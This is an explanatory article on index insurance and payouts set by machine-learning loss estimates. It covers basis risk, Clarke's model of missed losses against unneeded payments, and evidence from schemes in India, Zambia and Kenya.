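# Payouts set by learned models: what index insurance teaches about errors, testing and appeals

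## How index insurance works, and when a model becomes the index

Index insurance pays according to a measured quantity, called the index, such as rainfall at a weather station or the greenness of pasture in satellite images. The insurer does not inspect the policyholder's loss or use it to calculate the payment. Insurers, governments and aid agencies have offered index insurance since the 1990s, much of it to farmers and herders in developing countries. Its main defect is basis risk, which means that the payment can differ from the policyholder's loss.

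Some schemes now use a machine-learning model as the index. The model estimates yields or losses from satellite images, weather records and past harvests. Payments based on these estimates also carry basis risk, so the record of index insurance, including its failures, is a good guide to building or judging a payout model.

### Why insurers stopped inspecting small farms

Indemnity insurance, the older kind of crop insurance, pays for losses that an assessor has inspected in the field. In the standard formula that the magazine Rural 21 describes, the assessor compares the original crop with what remains after the damage. The visit costs little relative to the sum at stake on a large commercial farm, but not on a farm of a few acres. With small farms, the assessor may also have only a short time around harvest to reach many remote plots.

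Ceballos, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Picture-based crop insurance*, put the cost of crop-cutting experiments at $10.71 per farmer in a trial with wheat growers in the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana. In these experiments, field staff harvest and weigh the crop from small random plots, here two separate square metres of wheat. The cost was roughly 700 rupees at the exchange rate of the time, while the premium for the extra cover on trial was 660 rupees an acre. The two sums are not directly comparable because an insurer would normally check only the farms that claimed, although nearly everyone claims after a drought.

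Inspection also leaves the insurer at a disadvantage because farmers know things it doesn't. Moral hazard occurs when insured people take less care because somebody else will bear the loss. A farmer who expects payment for a ruined crop, for example, has less reason to spend money saving it. Adverse selection occurs when high-risk and low-risk people face the same price, so high-risk people tend to buy a policy and low-risk people tend to stay away. The insurer then has to raise the premium to match the riskier group that remains, which drives out more low-risk farmers and pushes the premium up again.

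Governments tried to pay these costs themselves. In *Agricultural Insurance*, Ceballos, Hazell and colleagues trace government programmes from the United States in 1938 to the late 1970s, when public subsidies worldwide ran to several billion dollars a year. Evaluations in the 1980s found serious moral hazard and, in many countries, corruption. By the end of the century, governments had closed or overhauled most of the programmes.

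An index removes the need for a visit and reduces both of the other problems. Neglecting a field does not change the rainfall, so the farmer still has every reason to protect the crop (Lichtenberg and Iglesias Martínez, 2022, *Index Insurance and Basis Risk*). Everyone in the area buys on the same terms and payment scale, so farmers who know their field is worse than the neighbours' cannot profit from that knowledge.

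### The payment function

A simple drought contract contains three numbers. The trigger, T, is the index value at which payment begins. The exit point, E, is the lower value at which the payment stops growing, and M is the maximum payment. If the gauge records R millimetres of rain over the insured period, then:

- with R at or above T, the payment is 0;
- with R between E and T, the payment is M × (T − R) / (T − E);
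- with R at or below E, the payment is M.

The 2011 World Bank chapter *Introduction to Weather Index Insurance* uses a trigger of 100 mm of rain and an exit point of 50 mm. Suppose the maximum payment is $1,000. If the season brings 120 mm, the contract pays nothing. At 80 mm, the shortfall is 20 mm out of a possible 50, so the contract pays 40% of the maximum, or $400. At 60 mm it pays $800, and at 50 mm or less it pays the full $1,000.

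The payout calculation does not take the crop's condition into account. A farmer with a healthy, irrigated field collects $400 at 80 mm of rain, and a farmer whose plants have died collects nothing at 101 mm.

Real contracts are usually more complex, because a dry spell at flowering can ruin a crop even when the season's total rainfall looks adequate. The World Bank chapter describes contracts that split the season into phases, typically three for grain, with separate triggers and limits for each. India's weather-based scheme works this way and covered about 2.6 million farmer applications in the 2026 monsoon season. PIB's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026), a briefing from the Indian government's press office, calls weather readings a "proxy" for crop damage.

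### Two sources of basis risk

A payment can miss a farmer's loss because the index got the whole area wrong, or because the farmer had a different season from the neighbours. The first part of basis risk is design error and the second is individual deviation. Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, separate the two by comparing each household's loss with the average loss of its area. Write the farmer's loss as L, the area's average loss as A and the payment as P, all as shares of the sum insured. Then:

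L − P = (L − A) + (A − P)

The first bracket is the individual deviation and the second is the design error. Suppose that in the season with 80 mm of rain, when the contract pays 40%, the village lost 55% of its crop on average and one farmer lost 75%. The payout is 35 points less than that farmer's loss, with 20 points from individual deviation and 15 from design error, because the index understated the village's loss. A neighbour who lost only 30% comes out 10 points ahead, because an individual deviation of −25 points more than offsets the same design error.

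Design error and individual deviation also need different remedies. A better index reduces design error but not individual deviation, which shrinks only when the insurer draws smaller or more uniform areas. Even a perfect forecast of a district's harvest would therefore leave individual farmers with wrong payments. Stigler and Lobell (2021), in *Optimal index insurance and basis risk decomposition*, complain that researchers often overlook this distinction and treat finding the best predictor of yields as if it were finding an index without basis risk.

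Their own version of the split is stricter. They measure basis risk as the share of the variation in a field's yield that the index fails to explain, averaged over all the fields in an insurance zone. The lowest value any index could achieve for that zone is the risk that comes from grouping the fields into one zone, and anything above that minimum is design error. If the minimum is high, work on a better index is largely wasted, and the insurer should redraw the zones.

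The plain average is not always the best index in this sense. In a test using satellite estimates of maize yields on 200 Kenyan fields, about half of the indices built from ten randomly chosen fields beat the average of all 200. The area average is therefore a convenient but slightly imperfect benchmark for design error.

### The two-by-two table

A single season is often judged more crudely, by whether there was a serious loss and whether the insurance paid, which gives four possible outcomes. Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo (2016), in *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection*, report how often each one occurred for 270 rainfall products sold in one Indian state, using nine years of data.

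| | Good year (yield above 30% of average) | Bad year (yield at or below 30% of average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No payment, or an insignificant one** | 1,481 | 75 (missed losses) | 1,556 |
| **Significant payment** | 801 (unneeded payments) | 73 | 874 |
| **Total** | 2,282 | 148 | 2,430 |

A missed loss is a real loss for which the index pays nothing or far too little, and it can leave a family worse off than if it had not bought the policy. An unneeded payment is one made where there was no loss. Morsink and colleagues call these errors downside and upside basis risk, and other writers call them negative and positive basis risk. Morsink and colleagues also describe the 2,430 cases as farmers, but 270 products over nine years gives exactly 2,430, so each case is more likely one product in one year.

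These products made a significant payment in 73 of 148 bad years (49%) and in 35% of good years. That is a weak link between loss and payment, but the "good" years include some serious losses. A farmer who harvested 40% of a normal crop is counted as having a good year, so some of the 801 payments in good years met real losses, and some of the 1,481 non-payments were failures. These counts depend on where the cut-off for a serious loss is set.

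Whether a policy pays also depends on the cause of the loss. Morsink and colleagues give the example of Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana who pays a premium of 100 cedi for 1,000 cedi of drought cover. Locusts damage her crop, floods destroy the rest, and the drought index correctly triggers no payout. The policy did what it promised, but judged by her harvest this is a missed loss of the worst kind, because she has also paid the premium and borrowed to buy seed and fertiliser.

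### A fitted model as the index

A learned loss estimate is a loss or yield figure from a model fitted to past data. Once it sets compensation, it is an index. In a rainfall contract, the insurer feeds a gauge reading into the payment function. With a learned estimate, the model first turns images, weather and other inputs into an estimated loss, which the payment function then turns into money. The model learns from past cases in which somebody knew both the inputs and the loss, but nobody measures the current claimant's loss to settle the payment. Everything above therefore still applies, including the trigger, the four outcomes and the two parts of basis risk.

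This builds on older practice. Designers of rainfall contracts also compare past yields with weather data to find the measures that track yields best, and they adjust the trigger to each station. The designers of Kenya's index-based livestock insurance, on sale since 2010, went further by fitting a formula to records of past herd losses, so the index is a predicted livestock death rate. Jensen and colleagues point out that when an index is in the same units as the loss, an evaluator can compare the two and measure basis risk directly.

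Newer designs fit more of the contract to data. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026) proposes a common index for producers of renewable energy, with weights learned from the producers' own losses. A producer still receives nothing when the index is below the trigger, whatever the real loss. *Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance* (2025) replaces the payment schedule with a neural network that maps weather data directly to a payment. The more capable networks reduced basis risk but did not remove it.

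Existing schemes use such estimates for crops and pasture. PIB reports that India's national crop insurance now gives technology-based yield estimates a weight of at least 30%, and up to 50% in some states. The research organisation CSE reports that Madhya Pradesh gives them 100%. Kenya's national livestock programme uses a satellite measure of vegetation. India is also preparing nationwide pilots that would estimate crop damage from photographs. The same analysis would apply to a model that set payments for storm damage using aerial images, or for a dented car using the owner's pictures.

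### Where the comparison strains

Chiu (2019), in *Agricultural Index Insurance for Development Impact*, a toolkit for development agencies, writes that an index must be transparent, open to independent checking, and impossible for either the insurer or the insured to manipulate. Rainfall comes close to meeting these conditions. The contract states the trigger, and anyone with the policy and the station's records can calculate the payment by hand. But people can tamper with a rain gauge, so the World Bank chapter recommends secure stations with automatic recording.

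A learned estimate meets these conditions less easily. Its developers may retrain the model, and the same satellite images can then produce a different loss estimate and payment even if the policy wording stays the same. Rainfall contracts change too, and the World Bank chapter advises reviewing trigger levels every year, but a buyer can read the new level before paying the premium. With a model, buyers have that assurance only if the insurer fixes one version before the season and keeps it.

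Payouts are also harder to check. The models used in Madhya Pradesh include neural networks and combinations of several models, and a farmer could do little with the full code. A specialist with the code and the input data could still verify a payout by rerunning the calculation, but the farmer would have to rely on that specialist.

Claimants may also be able to influence the inputs. The discussion paper *Microinsurance and Disaster Risk Finance* states that index insurance preserves a farmer's effort only if the index covers an area larger than the farm or rests on something the farmer cannot control. A model that reads the claimant's own photographs meets neither condition. Its attraction is that an estimate for a single field removes the basis risk from individual deviation from an area average, leaving only error in the estimate. But Jensen and colleagues warn that the finer the scale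 of an index, the more room there is for moral hazard and adverse selection to return.

The wheat trial in Punjab and Haryana tested for this. All the farmers had weather cover and were asked to send in regular photographs of their crop. In half of the 50 villages, they also had cover for damage visible in the pictures. Ceballos and colleagues found no sign that the extra cover led farmers to use fewer inputs or harvest less. That result is reassuring but limited, because the trial ran for one season, the insurance was free, and human experts rather than a model judged the pictures.

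In the trial, 56% of farmers with only weather cover mistakenly believed it also paid for visible damage, probably because they had to send in photographs to keep it. A rain gauge is unlikely to create that impression. People who send pictures of their own loss may reasonably expect the payment to match it, even where the contract bases payment only on an estimate.

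## Deciding which payment errors to avoid first

Making an index's trigger more generous usually reduces missed losses, but it also leads to more unneeded payments in good years, which somebody has to fund. Before fitting a model or setting a trigger, the designer needs to decide how many unneeded payments are worth accepting to prevent one missed loss.

For a person who pays a premium, a missed loss is usually much worse than a payment made when there was no loss, because it comes when they are already poor. *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2011) shows that sufficiently cautious people would be right to refuse index insurance altogether, even at a subsidised price. The journal version, Clarke (2016), keeps the main results and adds a simple ratio for monitoring basis risk.

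### Clarke's model

A person has wealth w and suffers a loss L with probability p. The index pays with probability q. The person chooses what share of the loss to cover, α, so a payment is worth αL and the premium is:

P = q × m × αL

Here qαL is the expected payout and m is the pricing multiple, the premium divided by the expected payout. At m = 1 the insurer pays back, on average, everything it collects. At m = 1.2 it charges 20% more than the expected payout. A subsidy can bring m below 1.

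The last number, r, is the probability that a loss occurs and the index does not pay. It is a share of all years, so the share of losses that the index misses is r/p. Together, p, q and r determine the probability of each of the four outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Wealth without cover | Wealth with cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss, no payment (missed loss)** | r | w − L | w − L − P |
| **Loss, payment** | p − r | w − L | w − L − P + αL |
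| **No loss, no payment** | 1 − q − r | w | w − P |
| **No loss, payment (unneeded payment)** | q + r − p | w | w − P + αL |

Without insurance, the worst outcome is w − L. With index insurance it is w − L − P, because the buyer can lose the crop and the premium and receive no payment. Full indemnity insurance raises the worst outcome to w − P. Index insurance does improve the best outcome, because a buyer can have a good harvest and still receive a payment.

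Clarke holds p and q constant when he raises r, so the index pays as often as before and the premium stays the same. Each extra missed loss comes with an extra unneeded payment, which moves money from years when the person is poor to years when they are comfortable. Average wealth does not change, but a risk-averse person likes the arrangement less and buys less cover.

### A worked example

Suppose the person has 100 and loses 60 in one year out of five. The index also pays in one year out of five, and the pricing multiple is 1.2, so full cover costs 0.2 × 1.2 × 60 = 14.4.

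To compare the policies, we need a measure of how much worse it is to lose money when poor. The example uses the utility function −1/W, where W is wealth, so falling from 50 to 40 hurts as much as falling from 100 to about 67. Economists call this degree of caution a relative risk aversion of 2. Kenduiywo, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the quality of remote sensing products for agricultural index insurance*, assume the same value for Kenyan herders, citing experiments with small farmers in developing countries.

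The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed wealth that the person would value as highly as the gamble. For this utility function it is 1 divided by the average of 1/W. If the index misses 20% of losses, r is 0.04, and the person ends up with 25.6 in 4% of years, 85.6 in 92% and 145.6 in the other 4%. The average of 1/W is 0.01258, which gives a certainty equivalent of 79.5.

| Policy | Worst outcome | Certainty equivalent |
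|---|---|---|
| **No insurance** | 40.0 | 76.9 |
| **Full cover, perfect index** | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| **Full cover, index misses 20% of losses** | 25.6 | 79.5 |
| **Full cover, index misses 40% of losses** | 25.6 | 74.1 |

Average wealth is 85.6 in all three insured cases, so the entire drop from 85.6 to 74.1 comes from payments arriving in the wrong years. Full cover is better than no insurance only if the index misses fewer than about 29% of losses.

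Partial cover can still help when the index misses 40%. If the person insures a third of the loss, the certainty equivalent is 78.7, which is better than going without. The same is true of any share up to about 73%. Buyers can therefore protect themselves from a poor index by buying less cover, but a compulsory scheme with a fixed level of cover removes that option.

### Why the most cautious may buy least

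An infinitely risk-averse person judges a policy only by its worst outcome. Any index cover with a positive premium makes that outcome worse, so this person buys none. A person who doesn't mind risk also buys none when m is above 1, because the policy costs more than it returns on average. Demand is highest at some level of risk aversion between these two. Clarke proves this for two standard families of utility functions, except where the index is so poor or the cover so expensive that nobody with such a utility function buys any.

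In the worked example, with an index that misses 20% of losses, the best level of cover changes with caution as follows.

| Relative risk aversion | Best share of the loss to cover |
|---|---|
| **One third or less** | 0% |
| **1** | 46% |
| **2** | 55% |
| **5** | 36% |
| **10** | 18% |

Full cover lowers the certainty equivalent from 58.4 to 54.9 for the person with a risk aversion of 5, though the same policy helped the person with a risk aversion of 2. A designer who tests a payout rule only on a moderately cautious claimant can therefore approve one that harms more cautious people.

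In rainfall insurance trials in two Indian states, only 5–10% of households bought a policy, and the most cautious were particularly reluctant. Researchers had blamed distrust, confusion and lack of cash, but Clarke argues that a well-informed buyer might make the same choice. That may not be why these households stayed away, and he cites other work linking purchases to credit constraints and to a dislike of unknown odds. In an Ethiopian experiment, Clarke and Kalani (2012) found the highest take-up among people of intermediate wealth, which also fits a theory in which demand need not rise or fall steadily with wealth.

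In theory, refunding the premium after every missed loss would be an unusually cheap remedy. Insurance would then no longer make the worst outcome worse, and even the most cautious people would want full cover. In the example with 20% of losses missed, the refund would raise the premium from 14.4 to about 15.1 and the certainty equivalent of the person at 5 from 54.9 to 73.9. But somebody would have to identify the missed losses, and index insurance exists to avoid that expense. Clarke doubts that a formal insurer could identify them cheaply and suggests that local groups, which already know who lost a crop, might.

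### Where the result does not hold

Clarke's model has only one size of loss, and the index either pays or doesn't. Louaas and Picard (2022), in *On the design of optimal parametric insurance*, allow losses of any size and find that the result can reverse. They split the loss into the best estimate that the index allows and a leftover error. If the leftover error is independent of the index, more cautious people buy more cover, as they do with ordinary insurance. (This needs a further technical assumption, for example that people become less averse to a given gamble as they grow richer.)

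Comparing the worst outcomes shows why. Suppose an index always registers a disaster but can be 10 points too high or too low. The worst case is then a disaster with a payment 10 points short, which still leaves the policyholder much better off than having no insurance. In Clarke's model, by contrast, the worst case is a disaster with no payment.

Louaas and Picard also show that Clarke's result requires both risk aversion and what economists call prudence, a particular dislike of uncertainty when things are already going badly. With a quadratic utility function, which has no prudence, demand in Clarke's two-outcome setting always rises with risk aversion. Most economists would regard some prudence as realistic, so the result is relevant in practice, but it depends on the kind of error. A learned model whose loss estimates are off by 10 points every season is much less worrying than one that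 on rare occasions misses a ruined harvest, even if their average errors are the same.

### The maize calibration

Clarke also derives a limit that applies to every risk-averse buyer, however cautious. Index insurance can only be worth buying at m ≥ 1 if it raises average wealth in the years when a loss occurs. The average payment in those years therefore has to exceed the premium, which requires:

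r < p × (1 − qm)

In the worked example, the index would have to miss 76% of losses before it failed this test. That is a very lenient standard, but some real products may fail it.

Clarke tested it on weather insurance for maize, sold in 2009 in 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country. He took average yields for 1999–2007 and calculated what each product would have paid in each year, which gave 261 pairs of yields and payments. He expressed each payment as a share of the product's largest historical payment, then sorted the pairs by yield into 20 groups.

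The average payment was 29.7% across all the pairs and 52.0%, or 1.75 times as much, in the group with the lowest yields. No wider group of low-yield cases had a higher average. If the pricing multiple is above 1.75, the premium exceeds the average payment even in the worst years, and no risk-averse buyer should purchase any cover.

Demand is low well before that point. For buyers with constant relative risk aversion, the best level of cover never exceeds 9.6% of the maximum loss at m = 1, 2.7% at m = 1.25, or 0.9% at m = 1.5. Clarke cites estimated pricing multiples of 1.75 to 5.26 for seven unsubsidised Indian products, and another study with an average of 3.4.

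The figure of 1.75 is imprecise because the lowest-yield group contains only 13 cases. Changing one of the group's five zero payments to a full payment would raise the threshold to about 2.0, and changing one of its five full payments to zero could lower it to as low as 1.5. The pricing multiples also come from different products. Still, a multiple of 3.4 is far above any of these thresholds. A single farmer's losses would also probably match the payments less closely, because the yields are subdistrict averages and leave out individual deviation.

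A designer can easily repeat this calculation for a learned loss estimate by dividing the average payment in the worst years by the average payment in all years and comparing the result with the pricing multiple. Passing this test shows only that some risk-averse buyer might want the product.

### What each error costs the buyer

Clarke's model adds missed losses and unneeded payments together, so it doesn't show how much harm each does. We can separate them in the worked example, starting with the perfect index, which has a certainty equivalent of 85.6, and keeping the pricing multiple at 1.2.

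If the index misses losses in 4% of years and makes no unneeded payments, the premium falls to 11.5 and the certainty equivalent to 81.6. If it catches every loss but makes unneeded payments in 4% of years, the premium rises to 17.3 and the certainty equivalent falls to 84.1. The missed losses cost 4.0 and the unneeded payments 1.5. For the more cautious person, with a relative risk aversion of 5, the missed losses cost 25.5 and the unneeded payments 2.1.

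The moderately cautious person would accept unneeded payments in up to about 11% of years to avoid missed losses in 4% of years, a ratio of nearly three to one. The ratio depends on the size of the loss, the price and the person, so a designer should recalculate it for the people a scheme covers.

Unneeded payments harm the buyer, although they can look like a gift. Kenduiywo and colleagues explain this with a 25% mark-up, at which every dollar of payout costs the buyer $1.25 in premiums. Paying that much can make sense for a dollar that arrives after most of the herd has died, but it is a bad deal for one that arrives in a good year.

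They then compared 24 satellite and rainfall indices for hypothetical livestock insurance in Marsabit, in northern Kenya, using survey records of herd losses. For each index, they calculated what share of a perfect contract's benefit it would deliver, again in certainty equivalents. The best delivered about 50%. Much of the shortfall came from two severe losses for which the index paid nothing, when herds worth $1,000 fell to about $400 and $500.

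Some less accurate models provided better insurance than the most accurate one. Accuracy here means R², the share of the variation in losses that a model explains. The model with the highest R², 0.51, delivered only 42% of the possible benefit, while others with an R² as low as 0.36 delivered about 50%. Two models had the same R² of 0.41, but one delivered 50% of the possible benefit and the other 41%. The one that delivered 41% was better at predicting small losses, for which the contract paid nothing, but it badly underestimated large ones. The data cover only eight years and 15 locations, so the ranking of particular satellites may not last. The warning about R² applies more generally, because a standard accuracy score gives no extra weight to errors that affect people in distress.

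This doesn't mean a designer should always lean toward overpaying. *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) looks for the best weight to put on underpayment, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 treats underpayment and overpayment equally. An earlier paper, *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025), derives the payment rule that follows from a given weight. The 2026 paper simulates insuring a building in Florida against hurricanes, with payments that depend on wind speed.

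When actual damage was spread evenly around the average for a given wind speed, the best weight was 0.587. It rose to 0.724 when damage could run further above the average than below it, and dropped to 0.186 in the opposite case. The last figure is probably so low because damage couldn't go far above the average, so paying the average already covered most of the worst case and paying more would mostly overcompensate. The best weight was higher for more cautious buyers and lower when the mark-up was larger. Maier and Scherer stress that their damage model is only illustrative, so the directions of these effects are more useful than the numbers.

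The choice of measure can also hide missed losses completely. Clarke gives the example of a government that wants to minimise the number of people below a poverty line. If the line is 50 in the worked example, a person without insurance falls below it in 20% of years. Full cover with an index that misses 40% of losses cuts this to 8%. By the government's measure that is a great success, even though the person has 25.6 instead of 40 in those years and the certainty equivalent is lower than without insurance.

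### When the claimant pays no premium

Some compensation schemes charge recipients nothing. In 2020, the Indian state of Gujarat replaced the national crop insurance scheme for a year with one that was free to farmers. According to NDTV, the chief minister said the state did this because insurers had asked for very high premiums.

Clarke's reason for refusing cover no longer applies when P is zero. A missed loss leaves the person with w − L, the same as they would have had with no scheme. In the worked example, a free index that misses 40% of losses raises the certainty equivalent from 76.9 to 91.7, and even an infinitely cautious person has no reason to turn it down. But someone who relied on being covered, such as a farmer who borrowed for fertiliser because a scheme existed, can still end up worse off than if it had never existed.

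But a new payout model often replaces an older scheme. Suppose the old scheme was also free, inspected every loss and paid half of it. The person would have 70 after any loss, and the certainty equivalent would be 92.1. That is slightly better than the index, although the old scheme pays out an average of 6 a year and the index pays out 12. The index is then the better choice only if inspections would cost more than the difference in payouts, or would take so long that the money comes too late. Even if the index is better on average, people whose losses it misses are left with 40, when the old scheme would have left them with 70, so they have a real grievance even though the index is free.

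The money could also have gone to the same people as cash. Carter and Chiu (2018), in *A Minimum Quality Standard to Ensure Index Insurance Contracts Do No Harm*, propose that an index contract should do more for farmers than having no insurance, counting the premium "whoever pays" it. For subsidised schemes, they add a comparison with a cash transfer of equal cost. In the example, a government that spends 14.4 per person on the index could hand out 14.4 every year instead, giving a certainty equivalent of 93.7. An index that misses 20% of losses passes this test with a certainty equivalent of 95.7, but one that misses 40% fails with 91.7. Delivering cash also costs money, so the real comparison is slightly more favourable to the index.

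A free scheme also changes who bears the cost of unneeded payments. The recipient gains, and taxpayers pay for it or, if the budget is fixed, other claimants receive less. Claimants are unlikely to report this error, so the funder has to look for it.

### The insurer's side

An insurer has to survive its bad years, and unneeded payments make that harder. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints*, give a condition for keeping the chance of a loss-making year below a chosen limit. If there are n policyholders with independent claims, then:

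√n × θ × μ / σ ≥ z

Here μ is the average payment per policy, σ is its standard deviation, and θ is the mark-up, equal to m − 1. The number z depends on the chosen limit and is about 2.33 for a 1% chance.

With the perfect index in the worked example, μ is 12, σ is 24 and θ is 0.2, so the insurer needs about 540 policyholders. Suppose it sets the premium at 14.4 and then finds that the index triggers unneeded payments in an extra 2% of years. The average payment rises to 13.2, the mark-up shrinks to 9%, and the insurer needs about 2,300 policyholders. With unneeded payments in an extra 4% of years, it pays out everything it collects, and no number of policyholders would be enough. These figures ignore running costs, which also have to come out of the mark-up.

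If the insurer raises the premium, some customers will leave, which reduces n. Lopez and Nkameni point out that a higher mark-up therefore doesn't always make the insurer safer. In *Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance*, an insurer without competitors charges a higher mark-up when farmers care more about their worst outcomes. The people hurt most by missed losses could then also face the highest prices.

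Lopez and Nkameni also consider a catastrophe that hits many policyholders at once, and find that the mark-up then has to exceed a minimum level however many customers there are. Design error can have a similar effect, because it does not cancel out across a portfolio as individual deviations tend to. If a model wrongly detects a drought across a whole district, every policyholder there receives an unneeded payment in the same season, and having more customers in that district only increases the total paid out.

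The law may also limit how generous payments can be. Lopez and Nkameni keep payments at or below the loss that the index predicts, partly to hold down the price and partly because regulators may object to overcompensation. They note that in France a payment above the actual loss could count as "enrichment without cause", although it may be a defence that a real claim occurred. An insurer that wants to catch more of the severe losses may therefore need to estimate them better, because paying everybody more could be unaffordable and open to challenge.

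## Measuring how often real programmes missed losses

To find out how often an index misses losses, a researcher needs to know what the index paid, or would have paid, and what people lost in the same places and years. Records of losses are rare because index insurers save money by not collecting them. Researchers have used official area yields, farmers' memories and household surveys instead. Area yields can reveal design error, but detecting individual deviation requires data on individual people.

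### Weather cover in India and Zambia

Clarke, Mahul and colleagues (2012), in *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India*, studied a government scheme that covered more than 9 million farmers in 2010–11. They used weather records to calculate what all 270 products sold in one state in one year, for 12 crops in 13 districts, would have paid in each year from 1999 to 2007. They compared those payments with the crop's average yield in the same subdistrict. The two-by-two table from Morsink and colleagues in the first section almost certainly draws on the same 2,430 cases.

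Payments rose only slightly as yields fell. The average correlation between payments and yields was −0.14, where 0 means no link and −1 means payments rise in exact step with falling yields. For some crops, payments were lower in worse years.

| Subdistrict yield | Average payment, as a share of the sum insured | Chance of any payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero (total loss)** | 12% | about 67% |
| **Twice the average** | 6% | 45% |

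A subdistrict that lost its whole crop had a one-in-three chance of receiving nothing. The payments that arrived averaged only about 18% of the sum insured.

The figures for a total loss rest on little direct evidence, because only 148 of the 2,430 cases had yields at or below 30% of the average. Clarke and colleagues fitted a smooth curve that estimates the payment at each yield from cases with similar yields, but they defined "similar" broadly. Harvests as high as 80% of normal seem to count towards the estimate for a zero yield, though with less weight. If the products paid much more after a complete failure than after a mediocre harvest, the curve would understate the difference.

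The yield records contain errors too. They come from crop-cutting experiments, which had also determined payments under an older insurance scheme, and there were concerns that some officials had reported low yields to trigger claims. In those cases the weather index would appear to miss a loss that never happened. There was little sign of yields being overstated, so the finding that the index paid out in good years is more reliable than the finding that it missed losses. The state has gained weather stations since then, which may have improved the match between the index and yields.

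As in Clarke's maize test, the yields are subdistrict averages, so the weak correlation comes from design error and from mistakes in the yield data. Individual deviation probably made most farmers' protection even worse. Because the design error was large, a better model could have helped a great deal here.

Zambia's insurance for small farmers has had nearly 4 million seasonal enrolments since 2017. IRI (2023), a climate research institute at Columbia University, tested satellite rainfall contracts designed for the programme over about 40 years, using lists of the worst drought and flood years from farmers in nearly 1,000 villages. It counted a payment as significant if it was among the largest 25%. In the average district, the contracts would have made a significant payment in fewer than half of the farmers' eight worst years. Random payments would have matched about a quarter of those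 years.

Farmers can easily misdate a drought from decades ago, and each mistake looks like a missed loss, so IRI treats its result as an upper bound on basis risk. When it averaged the data over whole provinces, the share of matched years rose to 50–60%. Averaging removes real local differences along with errors of memory, so this rise does not mean the contracts protected people better than the district figures suggest.

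IRI also compared the contracts with official provincial maize yields, which don't depend on memory. In drought-prone areas, individual contracts caught 40–75% of the worst harvests. In areas where too much rain is the main danger, they caught only 25–40%, so the weakest did no better than chance. Even accurate rainfall totals can miss a flood, because damage also depends on where the water collects.

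### Herd losses in northern Kenya

Kenya's livestock insurance has much better loss data, because researchers surveyed the same herding families every year from 2009 to 2012. Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2016), in *Index insurance quality and basis risk*, used these surveys to compare the index with each family's losses over eight half-year seasons, for 736 families in Marsabit who had animals throughout. A family's loss for a season was the number of animals that died, divided by the sum of the starting herd and any animals added.

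Each administrative division has its own index, a livestock death rate predicted from satellite measurements of pasture. Payments begin when the index passes 15%, so an index of 25% pays 10% of the insured value. Jensen and colleagues regard the product as close to a best case for this kind of insurance, partly because its designers chose the formula to minimise basis risk.

Even so, the index made many mistakes at the division level. Four divisions over eight seasons give 32 comparisons, and average herd losses exceeded 15% in ten of them. The index missed four of those ten and triggered payments in eight of the other 22. In the ten high-loss cases, the average loss was 26% of the herd and the average index value was 18%.

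To compare risk with and without insurance, Jensen and colleagues squared the part of each loss above 15%, so a loss 20 points over the trigger counts four times as much as one 10 points over. For insured families, they squared only the part that the payment did not cover. They left out premiums. By this measure, insurance removed 63% of the severe-loss risk shared by families in a division, but left the average family with 69% of its own severe-loss risk.

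The difference comes from families whose losses were much worse than the average for their division. In seasons when a family lost more than 15% of its herd, the average loss was 39%. The index averaged 15% in those cases, which is just where payments begin.

In 16 of the 5,888 family-seasons, the commercial premium would have left a fully insured family with less than nothing. More than half of the families would still have been better off with full cover at that price than with no cover, at every level of risk aversion the study tried.

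The 69% figure also makes the insurance look slightly better than it was, because it gives every family's percentage the same weight. Families with a higher risk of severe losses tended to have a smaller proportion of that risk removed. About 80% of all the families' combined risk remained after insurance.

### What a better model would leave

The Kenyan data can be used to estimate how much a better model could achieve. Suppose the families started with 100 units of severe-loss risk. Insurance left about 80. Design error in seasons when a whole division suffered accounted for about 6 of those, and individual deviation accounted for nearly all the rest. Even a model that predicted every division's average loss perfectly would leave roughly three-quarters of the original risk.

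The subtraction is only approximate, because the parts do not add up exactly. In the eight seasons with mild average losses, some payments went to families who had lost many animals. A perfect index for the division would not have triggered those payments, so correcting the index could help even less than the subtraction suggests.

Individual deviation is large, even in a place known for drought, because drought did not affect every herd equally and families also lost animals for other reasons, in good seasons as well as bad ones. Drought was the largest cause of livestock deaths in the survey, accounting for 47% of them.

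The survey probably exaggerates the imbalance. Families had to remember a year of births, deaths, purchases and sales, and some will have made mistakes. Those mistakes tend to cancel out in a division's average but stay in each family's record, where they look like individual deviation. The sample also excludes families who had no animals for a season, including any who had lost their whole herd to drought. Both problems make shared losses look less important than they were. But individual deviation was more than ten times the size of design error, so a moderate correction would not change which matters more.

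Jensen and colleagues found that ordinary household characteristics and location together explained only about 3% of the variation in how far a family's losses departed from the division's average. The characteristics included herd size and composition, income, savings, age and the number of dependants. To predict these departures, a developer would need to give the model information much more directly related to the loss, such as evidence about the condition of the animals.

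### How far smaller zones can help

The remaining option is to draw smaller zones. Jensen and colleagues calculated, at three scales, how much of the variation in herd losses was shared between families. Stigler and Lobell did a similar calculation for maize, using satellite estimates of yields on 159,600 Kenyan fields from 2016 to 2019. The table gives the largest share of the variation that a perfect index could explain in each case.

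| Loss and zone | Share of variation a perfect index could explain |
|---|---|
| **Herd deaths: whole study area** | 11% |
| **Herd deaths: division** | 16% |
| **Herd deaths: sublocation** | 22% |
| **Maize: whole country** | 41% |
| **Maize: county (2,429 km² on average)** | 48% |
| **Maize: sub-county (427 km²)** | 50% |
| **Maize: ward (97 km²)** | 52% |

Replacing Kenyan counties with wards makes the zones 25 times smaller but raises the limit for maize by only four percentage points. Much of the variation is therefore between nearby fields. Stigler and Lobell cite a limit of about 75% for maize in US counties, which are on average 17 times larger than a Kenyan ward.

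The limits for maize are probably too high, because they rest on only four years of data. With so few years, the best possible index will always explain at least a third of the variation, even if the fields have nothing in common. The figures for herds come from a different calculation that doesn't have this problem, which may partly explain why they are so much lower.

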